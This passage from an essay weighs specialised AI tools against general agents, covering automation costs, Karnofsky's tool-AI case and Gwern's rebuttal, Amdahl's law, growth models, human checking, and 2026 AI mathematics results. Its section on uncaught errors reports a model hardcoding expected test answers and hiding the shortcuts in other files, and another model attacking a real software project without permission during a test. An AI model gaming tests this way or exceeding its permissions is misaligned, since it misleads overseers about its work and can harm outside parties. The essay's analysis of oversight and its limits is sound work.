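Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often cheapest in the long run. That fits their results for firms that build their own systems, but when systems are shared across the economy, nearly everything is fully automated. They regard economy-wide sharing as an upper limit and sharing within industries as more realistic. Even then, the AI did an average of 93.4% of the visual work in industry groups that chose partial automation. Full automation is achievable because the AI has to be only as accurate as an ordinary worker, who makes mistakes.

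The model probably makes partial automation look better than it is, because it includes no loss when a person takes over where the AI stops. The kidney specialists rejected correct suggestions from GPT-5, which suggests that handovers are less smooth than that. The model also leaves out any benefit from AI being more accurate than people, and it holds wages and the amount of work fixed. Airports might do more luggage checks, though, if the checks became much cheaper.

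### A worked illustration

A much simpler version shows why scale matters so much. It is an illustration and leaves out most of what Li and colleagues include. Let *W* be the cost of having people do all of a task, and *e* the share of the work still left to people once a firm has an AI. People then cost *W* × *e*. Suppose the AI costs *K*/*e*, where *K* is a fixed number, so halving the share left to people doubles the cost of the AI. The firm wants to minimise

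*K*/*e* + *W* × *e*.

Making *e* smaller raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where the two changes exactly balance, which calculus puts at *K*/*e*² = *W*. So the best share to leave to people is

*e* = √(*K*/*W*),

and the lowest total cost is 2√(*KW*). The table sets *K* to 1 and gives every cost in thousands of dollars.

| Cost with people alone (*W*) | Best share left to people (*e*) | Cost of the AI | Cost of the remaining people | Total |
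|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At the smallest size, the AI saves nothing, and below it the firm should stick with people, as the garage should. A firm that spends $10 million on the task should leave 1% of it to people, because going down to 0.1% would add $900,000 to the cost of the AI and save only $90,000 in wages. A service that does 100 times as much work would also pay $900,000 extra, but it would save $9 million, so it should leave only 0.1% to people.

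Sharing AI systems between firms weakens the sceptic's case that people will keep a large part of the work. If 100 firms each had a $10 million task and built their own systems, they would spend $10 million on people in total, compared with $1 million if they shared one system. Sharing is more likely wherever different firms need the same thing done, because companies that sell AI serve many customers at once.

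The same result can also support a sceptic's case for relying mainly on specialised tools. Every system in Li and colleagues' calculation does one narrow visual task. If shared specialised systems can take over nearly all common visual tasks, nobody needs AGI for those tasks, and the people who did them can do something else.

Sharing a system helps less with rare tasks. A museum may want to identify the farms in 3,000 old photographs of one valley. Few other organisations want this done, so *W* stays small however widely the museum shares its system, and by the formula the museum should use people or leave the farms unidentified. But *e* depends only on the ratio of *K* to *W*, so dividing *K* by 100 has the same effect on *e* as multiplying *W* by 100. A general model could reduce *K* in this way because thousands of other tasks have already helped to pay for its training. It could therefore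 make automation worthwhile for rare tasks, as sharing does for common ones.

That only works if the general model is good enough at a task nobody prepared it for. With a model that succeeds 15.8% of the time, the museum would spend most of its money on checking and would probably do better to hire a local historian, if it can find one. The success rate was 2.5% when the test began, so hiring a historian may not remain the better choice for long.

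## What is lost when a person stays in the loop

A person is *in the loop* when an AI system can't go ahead until somebody has checked, approved or done something. The sufficiency argument relies on people in the loop to do whatever specialised tools can't. Their wages are one cost, and the work also has to wait while they read the output, sleep or deal with something else. But they also have a chance to stop a mistake before it does harm.

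### The case for tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that wanted to build an AGI with safe goals. A forum user reposted this part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change a setting and look at another. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but it has no goal of its own and so no reason to trick him.

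Karnofsky described such software as working in two steps. It first calculates which action would do best on some measure. A tool then shows people the answer in a form they can understand, whereas an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the steps, they can keep all of the calculation and leave out the instruction to act. He thought this would probably work for AGI too, and that an AGI in tool mode could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

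His reasons for leaving decisions to people are reasons to keep a general system as a tool, even a very capable one. A sceptic can borrow them, but he was not arguing that nobody needs AGI.

Some people told Karnofsky that an AI able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent. He replied that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. Others said that a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He suggested that it could treat its existing data as fixed and display a request for more, and that people could stop reviewing certain kinds of request once these had proved safe. He concedes a lot with that last suggestion, because a tool whose owner keeps removing approval steps gradually turns into an agent.

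One objection was that somebody would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe ones.

The case also depends on people being able to judge what the tool displays. One critic pointed out that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, so nobody could easily see why it made a particular prediction. A driver can see that a suggested route crosses a closed bridge, but a minister who receives a 900-page economic plan from a tool may have no way to tell whether it would be wiser to approve or reject it.

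### Why Gwern expects agents to win

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools economically and in intelligence. The economic argument is partly that people want results. They use driving directions to get somewhere, and ideally they wouldn't have to drive. Agents can also be faster. In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, so a firm that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't.

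Gwern adds that the person contributes less as the AI improves, as happened in advanced chess. People who mostly approve a machine's choices also lose the skill needed to correct them, like drivers who follow a satnav without noticing where they are. The US Air Force had trouble hiring enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that heavy workloads were leading the remaining overseers to approve decisions without properly checking them.

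The argument about intelligence is that a system choosing how it learns should learn more from the same amount of data than one that takes whatever it is given. Gwern points out that learning involves choices, such as which examples to study, how long to think and what to look up. When researchers compare several drugs, for example, a fixed trial gives each drug to the same number of patients, but an adaptive one can send more patients to the drugs whose effects are hardest to measure, or stop early when the answer is clear. Gwern reports that such designs can be more efficient by 50% or more.

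This seems right, but most of the choices involved are internal. A model can decide which page of a medical archive to reread without having permission to prescribe anything. So the argument is a good reason to let systems choose how to think, but a weaker reason to let them spend money or send messages without asking. The two kinds of choice overlap, since getting better data may require running an experiment or contacting someone.

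Gwern also argues against the safety of tools, because a program that only displays advice still affects the world if enough people follow it. So many drivers follow Google Maps that its suggestions change the traffic, and if each driver takes the route that looks quickest, they can all end up moving more slowly.

### Testing the "superset" proof

To show that agents can't do worse than tools, Gwern offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. Let *T* be every way a system could behave if it could only send messages, and *A* every way it could behave if it could also act. Everything in *T* is in *A* as well, because a system that can act can also decide not to. If *V* measures how well a way of behaving turns out, then

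best *V* in *A* ≥ best *V* in *T*.

The agent matches the tool where actions don't help and beats it where they do.

The inequality is correct, but it concerns the best possible agent, and a developer still has to produce a good one. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it will operate long enough to make up for what it loses by trying things out. These conditions can fail. Suppose an agent pays the bills of a household that receives 200 invoices a year, and one invoice in 1,000 is a convincing fake. The household will see a fake about once every five years, which is too rarely for the agent to learn to recognise them from that household's bills. A company with a million such customers would see 200,000 fakes a year and could train the agent on those, so the assumption of enough data is more reasonable for a widely used system than for a new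 or unusual one.

The proof also relies on *V* measuring what people care about. If *V* is a bad measure, a system that can act in more ways has more ways to score well on it. For example, if the developer rewards the agent for keeping bills low, the highest-scoring behaviour in *A* may be to cancel the home insurance. A tool with the same flaw would only recommend cancelling it, and its owner would ignore the recommendation.

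Most importantly, the proof compares an agent with a tool by itself, although people act on what their tools recommend. The owner can pay any invoice the tool recommends paying, so the owner and the tool together can do nearly everything the agent can, only later and with more effort. The agent's advantage is therefore the time and attention it saves the owner, who loses the chance to veto its actions. *A* also includes agents that ask before doing anything they can't undo, and the proof gives no reason to prefer a fully independent agent to one of those.

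### Passive software and prediction

Most of the software people use is still passive, which is odd if tools tend to turn into agents. One forum critic pointed out that spreadsheets and word processors do nothing until somebody types in them, and that no rival has replaced them by acting unprompted. The critic added that even the owners of a trading program want to limit its independence, because it might lose their money or break the law.

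This is a fair reply to the claim that more agency is always better. But agents can now open a spreadsheet and fill it in, so a program can stay passive even when people no longer operate it.

Another critic accepted that companies would build useful agents, but argued that a language model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict text. The critic thought a model could never get the trillions of training steps it needs by acting in the world and waiting for the results. For models like GPT-3.5, the critic estimated that about 99.9% of the computation went into prediction, and described everything added later as a light adapter that makes the result useful.

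If that is right, people can have most of the intelligence without the agency, which supports Karnofsky. But a light adapter is easy to add, so anyone who has the predictor is close to having an agent. Gwern noticed that GPT-3 could play the part of an agent even though its developers had trained it only to predict text. The 99.9% figure is also out of date, because developers now put much more computation into training models by trial and error on tasks.

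AI companies have good commercial reasons to take people out of the loop. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that users want agents and investors are excited about them. It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, because longer tasks require more initiative. A model that stops every few minutes to ask what to do next will take longer to finish a long task.

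### How much a person slows things down

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a law that explains why adding processors to a computer speeds up a program less than people expect. It applies equally well to people. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share *s* of that time goes on steps that stay at human speed. Software does everything else *k* times as fast as before. The job now takes

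*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*,

so it is faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

As *k* grows, (1 − *s*)/*k* shrinks towards zero and *s* doesn't change, so the gain approaches 1/*s* but never exceeds it.

For example, a builder might take ten hours to prepare a quote, spending nine on measuring the drawings and pricing the materials, and one on checking the figures and deciding what to charge. If software takes over the nine hours of work, the builder's share, *s*, is 10%, so the quote can be prepared at most ten times as fast.

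| Speed of the software compared with the builder (*k*) | Time per quote | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 1 hour 54 minutes | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1 hour 5 minutes | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour and half a minute | 9.9 |
| Unlimited | 1 hour | 10 |

Raising the software's speedup from 100 times to 1,000 times saves about five minutes per quote. Once the software is fast, the builder would gain much more from a mediocre system that did half of the checking. Gwern similarly argues that agents may be worth using even if they are worse than people in many respects, provided they remove the slowest step. In Gwern's trading example, a person accounts for half of the delay, so *s* is 50% and speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's trading speed.

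The law applies to the time each job takes, so the builder can double the number of quotes by hiring a second person to check them, although each customer still waits an hour. A second checker doesn't help a trading firm, or a hospital whose network is under attack, because they need each decision made quickly.

The person's share can also grow. If the builder no longer measures the drawings, checking the software's figures may take two hours instead of one, and the ceiling falls to five.

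Amdahl's law is an argument for autonomy rather than generality, since narrow systems such as trading programs, autopilots and robot vacuum cleaners already act without approval. The case for generality is that the steps left to people tend to be varied. In the builder's last hour, he may ring the customer about an odd measurement, notice that the drawings leave out a drain, and guess how badly a rival wants the job. A general system is most useful for work like this, because engineers would otherwise have to build a specialised agent for each of these tasks and for whatever comes up in the next quote.

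### From one job to a whole economy

Economists apply a similar idea to whole economies. They call a task a *weak link* if a shortage of it holds back everything else. For example, a shortage of electricians delays a housing estate however fast machines make the bricks. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of bricks can't make up for having too few electricians.

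The formula is simplest when σ is 1/2. Let *H* be the amount of work done on the tasks that stay with people and *M* the amount done on the tasks that machines take over, while *a* and *b* are constants for how much each kind matters. Output, *Y*, is then given by

1/*Y* = *a*/*H* + *b*/*M*.

This is a harmonic average, the kind that gives a car's average speed over equal distances, so the slow part counts heavily. In a competitive economy, the share of all spending that goes on the human tasks is *s* = *aY*/*H*. Now suppose the machines become infinitely productive. The term *b*/*M* vanishes and output rises to *H*/*a*. Dividing that by the old output gives

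*H* / (*aY*) = 1/*s*.

That is the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law, except that *s* is now a share of spending instead of a share of time.

This assumes that the people the machines replace stop working. Suppose instead that they all move to the remaining tasks, and that people did all the work at first and were equally good at every task. If the remaining tasks originally took 10% of the workforce, they now get all of it, so *H* becomes ten times as large. In general, *H* grows by a factor of 1/*s*, which multiplies the original gain of 1/*s*, so output rises by a factor of 1/*s*². With *s* at 10%, output rises tenfold if the replaced people stop working and a hundredfold if they all move.

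*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives formulas for other values of σ. The gain is (1/*s*) to the power σ/(1 − σ) if people stay put, and (1/*s*) to the power 1/(1 − σ) if they move. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the weak links much more restrictive.

| Share left to people (*s*) | σ = 0.5, people stay put | σ = 0.5, people move | σ = 0.3, people stay put | σ = 0.3, people move |
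|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Epoch AI's *GATE* model lets users assume either that displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they leave work for good. Reality is probably somewhere in between. A translator who loses her job can learn to run a nursery, but she can't become an electrician by next week, and she may be worse at her new job than the people already doing it.

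The table gives some support to both sides. Tools that did 90% of all work could make a country many times richer, so a sceptic can reasonably say they would be enough for most purposes. But the gain has a limit, however good the tools become, unless something takes over the last 10%.

### What growth models conclude

Jones and Tonetti use their formula to estimate how much automation alone could raise output. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 1/2, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. If infinitely productive AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by about 18% with σ at 0.3 and by 50% with σ at 1/2, and would more than triple with σ at 3/4. The 18% figure is cautious partly because it assumes that nobody who used to do cognitive work does anything else useful afterwards.

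Their evidence for a low σ includes the share of income that goes to computers. Chips have some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that pays for information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computing could easily stand in for other things, firms would probably have bought so much of it that its share rose. This is good evidence about computers that needed people to operate them, but weaker evidence about a system that can operate them itself, because such a system could do some of the work that made people scarce.

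History also shows how much the range of automated tasks matters. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but automated no new tasks, they would have lost at least 87% of their growth in *total factor productivity* (output relative to the workers and equipment used to produce it). The estimate is shaky because they had ChatGPT judge which tasks firms had automated and when. But it fits the formula, since improving machines for the same tasks soon stops helping much.

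Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Income can't literally become infinite, so the model is no longer a useful guide at that point. If 5% of tasks could never be automated, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at them. Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class.

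Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists expect much less growth than AI researchers do largely because they treat bottlenecks as serious constraints. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, reports 13% growth in 2040 as Jones's fastest scenario and predicts at least 30%, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner. Both sides can use the same formula, but they disagree about how quickly *s* will shrink, which the formula doesn't determine.

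Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers what happens if the work that only people can do shrinks to nothing. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power, and assumes that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount or value of that work keeps rising. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Other work is *supplementary*, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps, he suggests, academic economics.

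His main result is that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. If they did only half of it and people did the rest, the computers' half would keep expanding as computing power grew, while the people's half stayed the same size. It would then be profitable to move some computers over to the people's half. Once computers do all the bottleneck work, the economy grows as fast as its computing power. People can still earn wages, on average higher than before AGI, but no more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. Their share of all income falls towards zero as the rest of the economy grows.

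Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that computers can control whatever machines physical work needs, and he thinks enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch. His example is an AI therapist as good as the best in the world, which knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. Some patients would surely still want a person, and his model allows for that by assuming that such work would take a very large amount of computing power to automate.

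In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) disputes the assumption about physical work. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up an egg, are often hard for computers, and vice versa. Bara supposes that replacing an hour of human physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of cognitive work. In his example, each kind of work contributes half of output and computing power grows by about 22% a year. Computers take over the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. In between, workers get about half of all income. If some essential physical task can never be automated, they keep a fixed share of income forever.

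The dates mean little, because Bara's economy has only about 500,000 full-time workers and a larger workforce would take longer to replace, while computing power for AI has recently grown much faster than 22% a year. The order of events is more believable. His formula puts no ceiling on output because it sets σ at 1, where ever more cognitive work can make up for scarce physical work. Output in the example would still grow by about 10% a year while people did everything physical. So if people were still needed for physical work, their incomes would be protected, but whether that need would also hold back growth depends on σ.

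These models all cover decades, whereas *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) covers only the next ten years. Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over that period. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. According to MIT Sloan, he expects AI to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years. Combined with the 0.66% estimate, that implies an average saving of about 13% on those tasks.

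The multiplication is sound for small changes, so the result depends on the 5% and the 13%. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth *per year*, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu's figures also come from early evidence on AI. The 5% looks low now that agents can finish a day's programming unaided, though firms may be slow to use them.

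The 0.66% is an estimate for AI that does a small share of tasks somewhat more cheaply, and Amdahl's law would predict a small gain from that. It isn't an estimate of what AGI would do, so it doesn't prove that AI is overrated. It could also be a reason to want AI that does more of the tasks.

### When checking becomes the scarce input

If machines do most of the work and people approve it, then *s* is mostly checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies its point about the scarce time of experienced checkers to the whole economy. On this view, people's capacity to check the work and take responsibility for it replaces intelligence as the limit on growth.

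Ease of checking helps to explain which AI products caught on first. People can judge a chatbot's reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds.

A firm can get round the limit by checking only a sample. If the builder checks one quote in 20, checking time falls from an hour to an average of three minutes per quote, and the ceiling on the gain rises from 10 to 200. But if one quote in 50 contains a serious mistake, he will catch only one in 20 of those mistakes, and the firm has to accept the rest to get the higher ceiling.

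Firms also have a reason to check less than they should. Suppose an agent writes the safety instructions for a space heater, and an expert would charge $100 to check them. One set in 50 contains an error that does $20,000 of damage, and the firm pays only $2,000 of it. Skipping the check costs the firm $40 on average, so it saves $60, but its customers lose $360 on average. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this kind of hidden cost a "Trojan Horse" externality, and recommends liability rules that would make firms bear it. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, skipping the check would cost it $400 on average, so it would pay for the check.

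AI could check AI's work in place of a person. This works well where a program can test the result directly, for example by adding up a column of figures. For other work, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that it produces false confidence, because similar models miss many of the same errors. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both. If the second misses 70% of the errors the first missed, 7% get past both. A developer could lower that figure by using models trained in different ways, though they would probably still have learned from much of the same text.

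The supply of people who can check AI work well may also shrink. People learn to spot a bad contract by drafting many ordinary ones as juniors, and AI agents now do that drafting. Meanwhile, senior staff write down what they know to train the systems that will replace them. The paper predicts that both trends will leave fewer experts just as their judgement becomes most valuable, but it also suggests that people could practise on AI simulations and learn faster than they do now. No long-run data yet show which effect is bigger.

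*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes another task that may stay with people. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. A general system could take over much of this too, by suggesting and ranking hypotheses. But it can't settle on its own what people want, so deciding on aims may remain a human task even when it isn't difficult.

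### Errors nobody catches

In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes when faulty software sent the market a flood of unintended orders. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because a high-speed trading firm can't keep many people in its loops and stay profitable, and the few it has may not work out what is wrong in time. The software was narrow, so specialised agents can be dangerous in this way too.

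An agent's mistakes affect more people because it works fast and can be copied. A clerk who misreads a new housing benefit rule will get a few letters wrong before a colleague notices, but an agent could send the same wrong letter to 50,000 households overnight.

Some errors are also hard to see because the system does well on the measure people are watching. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code instead of solving the problem. The book also says users reported that the model put these shortcuts in other files, where they were harder to find. Someone who looked only at the test results would have approved the work.

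Agents can also do things that nobody asked for. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an account of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attacked a real software project without permission during a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test ran with open internet access and some safety filters off.

Jones points out that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they delay its benefits. A new hospital needs land, nurses, electricians and a working water supply, so superhuman software helps with only part of the job. An attacker may be able to shut a hospital down by breaking only one of these, and may need nothing more than superhuman software to do it. If so, dangerous uses of powerful AI could arrive well before the large economic gains.

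Keeping a person in the loop gives only partial protection. A supervisor who has to approve 500 actions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. If the last 3,000 were fine, she will probably stop reading them closely, and the firm will still have the delay of her review without much of the safety.

A more promising arrangement is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. An agent that runs a small company's accounts could sort receipts and draft invoices freely, but would have to ask before paying anyone or deleting a record. If every step used to take the same time, and one in 50 still needed approval at the old speed, the work could go at most 50 times faster, compared with no speedup if every step needed approval. The owner would also see few enough requests to think about each one. This works as long as the owner can tell in advance which actions are hard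 to undo. Sending an invoice looks harmless, for instance, but the agent could send one customer's invoice, with its prices, to a competitor.

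## Research and other open-ended work

*Open-ended work* is work whose goal, method or test of success is not fixed in advance. It includes most research, as well as starting a business, investigating a crime or deciding what to do with an empty shopping street. The sufficiency argument is weakest here, because people can't build a specialised tool for a task they haven't identified.

### Tools for tasks nobody has thought of

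To build a specialised system, engineers need to know what it is for, what it should learn from and how to test it. In research, people discover new tasks as they work. Suppose a team wants to know why some patients recover from an infection in days and others take months. It starts with hospital records, finds that the patients who recover quickly carry an unusual gut bacterium, and then needs to know how that bacterium stores iron. The team could not have commissioned a specialised system for the iron question at the start, because it did not know the question would arise.

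Useful methods also often come from other fields, as gene editing came from the study of bacteria. If science consisted of 60 fields, 60 specialised systems could cover them. But there would be 1,770 pairs of fields, and 34,220 groups of three, in which a method from one field might solve a problem in another. Most of these combinations are probably useless, and nobody can tell in advance which ones would justify building a specialised system.

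The sceptic can reply that people identify the tasks and then build the tools. Biologists wanted to predict protein shapes long before AlphaFold existed. People don't have to foresee every task if they can respond when one appears, and many new tasks are similar enough to old ones that an existing tool can do them. People are also general, so the argument from unidentified tasks counts only against specialised tools used without a person.

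That is a good reply when a task keeps coming up after somebody has identified it. It is weaker when a project needs a step only once, since a tool for that step would rarely be worth building. It also assumes that somebody notices the task. If the answer to a question in geometry lies in number theory, and nobody who knows the number theory is thinking about the geometry, nobody will ask for the tool. A general system that has learned from both literatures might make the connection, as one did in May 2026.

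### An old question about points

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

A finer grid gives more pairs. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point is one unit from any point five steps along its row or column, and from any point three steps along one axis and four along the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². That gives each point 12 partners (except near the edges), or about 6*n* pairs. Erdős used still finer grids and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed δ above zero, he thought, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* was large enough.

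An OpenAI model disproved this. OpenAI (2026) explains that Erdős's grids correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose additional symmetries produce more unit distances. For infinitely many values of *n*, its arrangements have at least *n*^(1+δ) unit-distance pairs for a fixed positive δ. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

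With 10^100 points, *n*^0.014 is only about 25, and the old grids give far more than 25 pairs per point. The new arrangements overtake them only for much larger numbers of points. A program that tests arrangements of points, the obvious specialised tool, would therefore never have found the answer, and its results would have made the false conjecture look true.

OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. Nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or given it software to search for proofs. Staff chose the problem from a collection of Erdős's questions they were using to test the model. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper that explains it more fully.

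This closely fits the argument from unidentified tasks. Algebraic number theorists already knew the techniques, which include infinite class field towers, a way of building endless sequences of number systems. They were surprised that the techniques could answer a question about points on a plane. Before May 2026, nobody would have commissioned a program to apply class field towers to plane geometry.

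### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Since the 1930s mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. They call this a *singularity*, or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

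On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen. In its solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin, speeding up as it shrinks, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem statement allows such a force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model as an internal one, still in training and significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It did unusually well on OpenAI's benchmarks in general, including mathematics, and the company mentions no special mathematical training. The model was therefore general, although staff aimed it at a few problems and did a good deal of steering:

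- On September 1 they heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones.
- They gave some groups the task of proving that the fluid always stays smooth, and others the task of proving that it can break down.
- Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
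- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens. Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

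Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who did not use AI. They produced a singularity by combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow with a smooth force. The combined force was not smooth, so the result didn't meet the conditions of the prize. The AI systems completed the remaining step by arranging a similar cascade of layers so that the total force stayed smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

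Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working on the same route. They had used several companies' general models to prove blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, and had a Lean-checked proof by August 22. The rumour that reached OpenAI turned out to be about them. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's models in this work, and his public statement raised the question of whether OpenAI's system had benefited from it.

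OpenAI denies this. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. It also recognises that the pair were first to solve the forced Euler problem.

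Even if OpenAI is right on every point, it learned something from the rumour, because a company with a lot of computing power is more likely to use it on problems that seem close to being solved. The dispute also shows a disadvantage of general AI for its users, since a mathematician who drafts unpublished ideas with a company's model has to trust a possible competitor.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, a question OpenAI's proof had left open. Their proof relied heavily on AI, and a computer can check it. The mathematician Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, covered the result in a post called *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

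This is the year's best example of people adding something to powerful AI. The comparison with OpenAI's agents is imperfect, because the pair had ten more weeks and could study OpenAI's published proof. The pair also used a general AI, so their work supports sceptics who think people will remain useful, but not those who think specialised tools are enough.

Specialised tools have made some progress on these equations. Engineers train a *physics-informed neural network* to obey a particular physical law. According to Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems*, Buckmaster and colleagues used one in 2023 to find the first stable singularity in the Euler equations, which still forms if the starting conditions change slightly. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and her team also used one on the Euler equations, without building on earlier researchers' work. In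 The New Indian Express' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics*, she describes OpenAI as "more reliant on humans than we are in some sense", though she notes that people still had to design and test her network. This work is fair evidence that a narrow tool can contribute to frontier research, but the tool was for the simpler equations, and people had already identified the task.

### Four thousand problems at once

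On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had given about 4,000 problems to its model, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) identifies as the one that solved Navier–Stokes. People steered the model far less this time. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, and that the average result took about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

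If each of the 4,000 attempts took three hours, one copy of the model would need 12,000 hours, or 500 days, and 1,000 copies would need 12 hours.

The results cover algebra, geometry, probability, logic and theoretical computer science. One concerns multiplying *matrices*, tables of numbers that appear throughout scientific computing. When the number of rows and columns doubles, the school method takes eight times as much work. The best previous method took about 5.2 times as much, and the new result reduces that to about 4.8. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026) points out in *New Math from OpenAI* that the new method isn't faster for tables of any practical size.

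People did more on a few of the results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists work on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers, as an exception to the usual procedure, and people edited that paper to make it readable. It is less clear whether people chose all the questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of them itself, because those questions seemed so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI didn't answer a magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did some of the work of identifying tasks, which the sceptic leaves to people.

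Not all of the proofs are reliable. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others. None of the three had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the unchecked ones to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would show the model's limits much more clearly.

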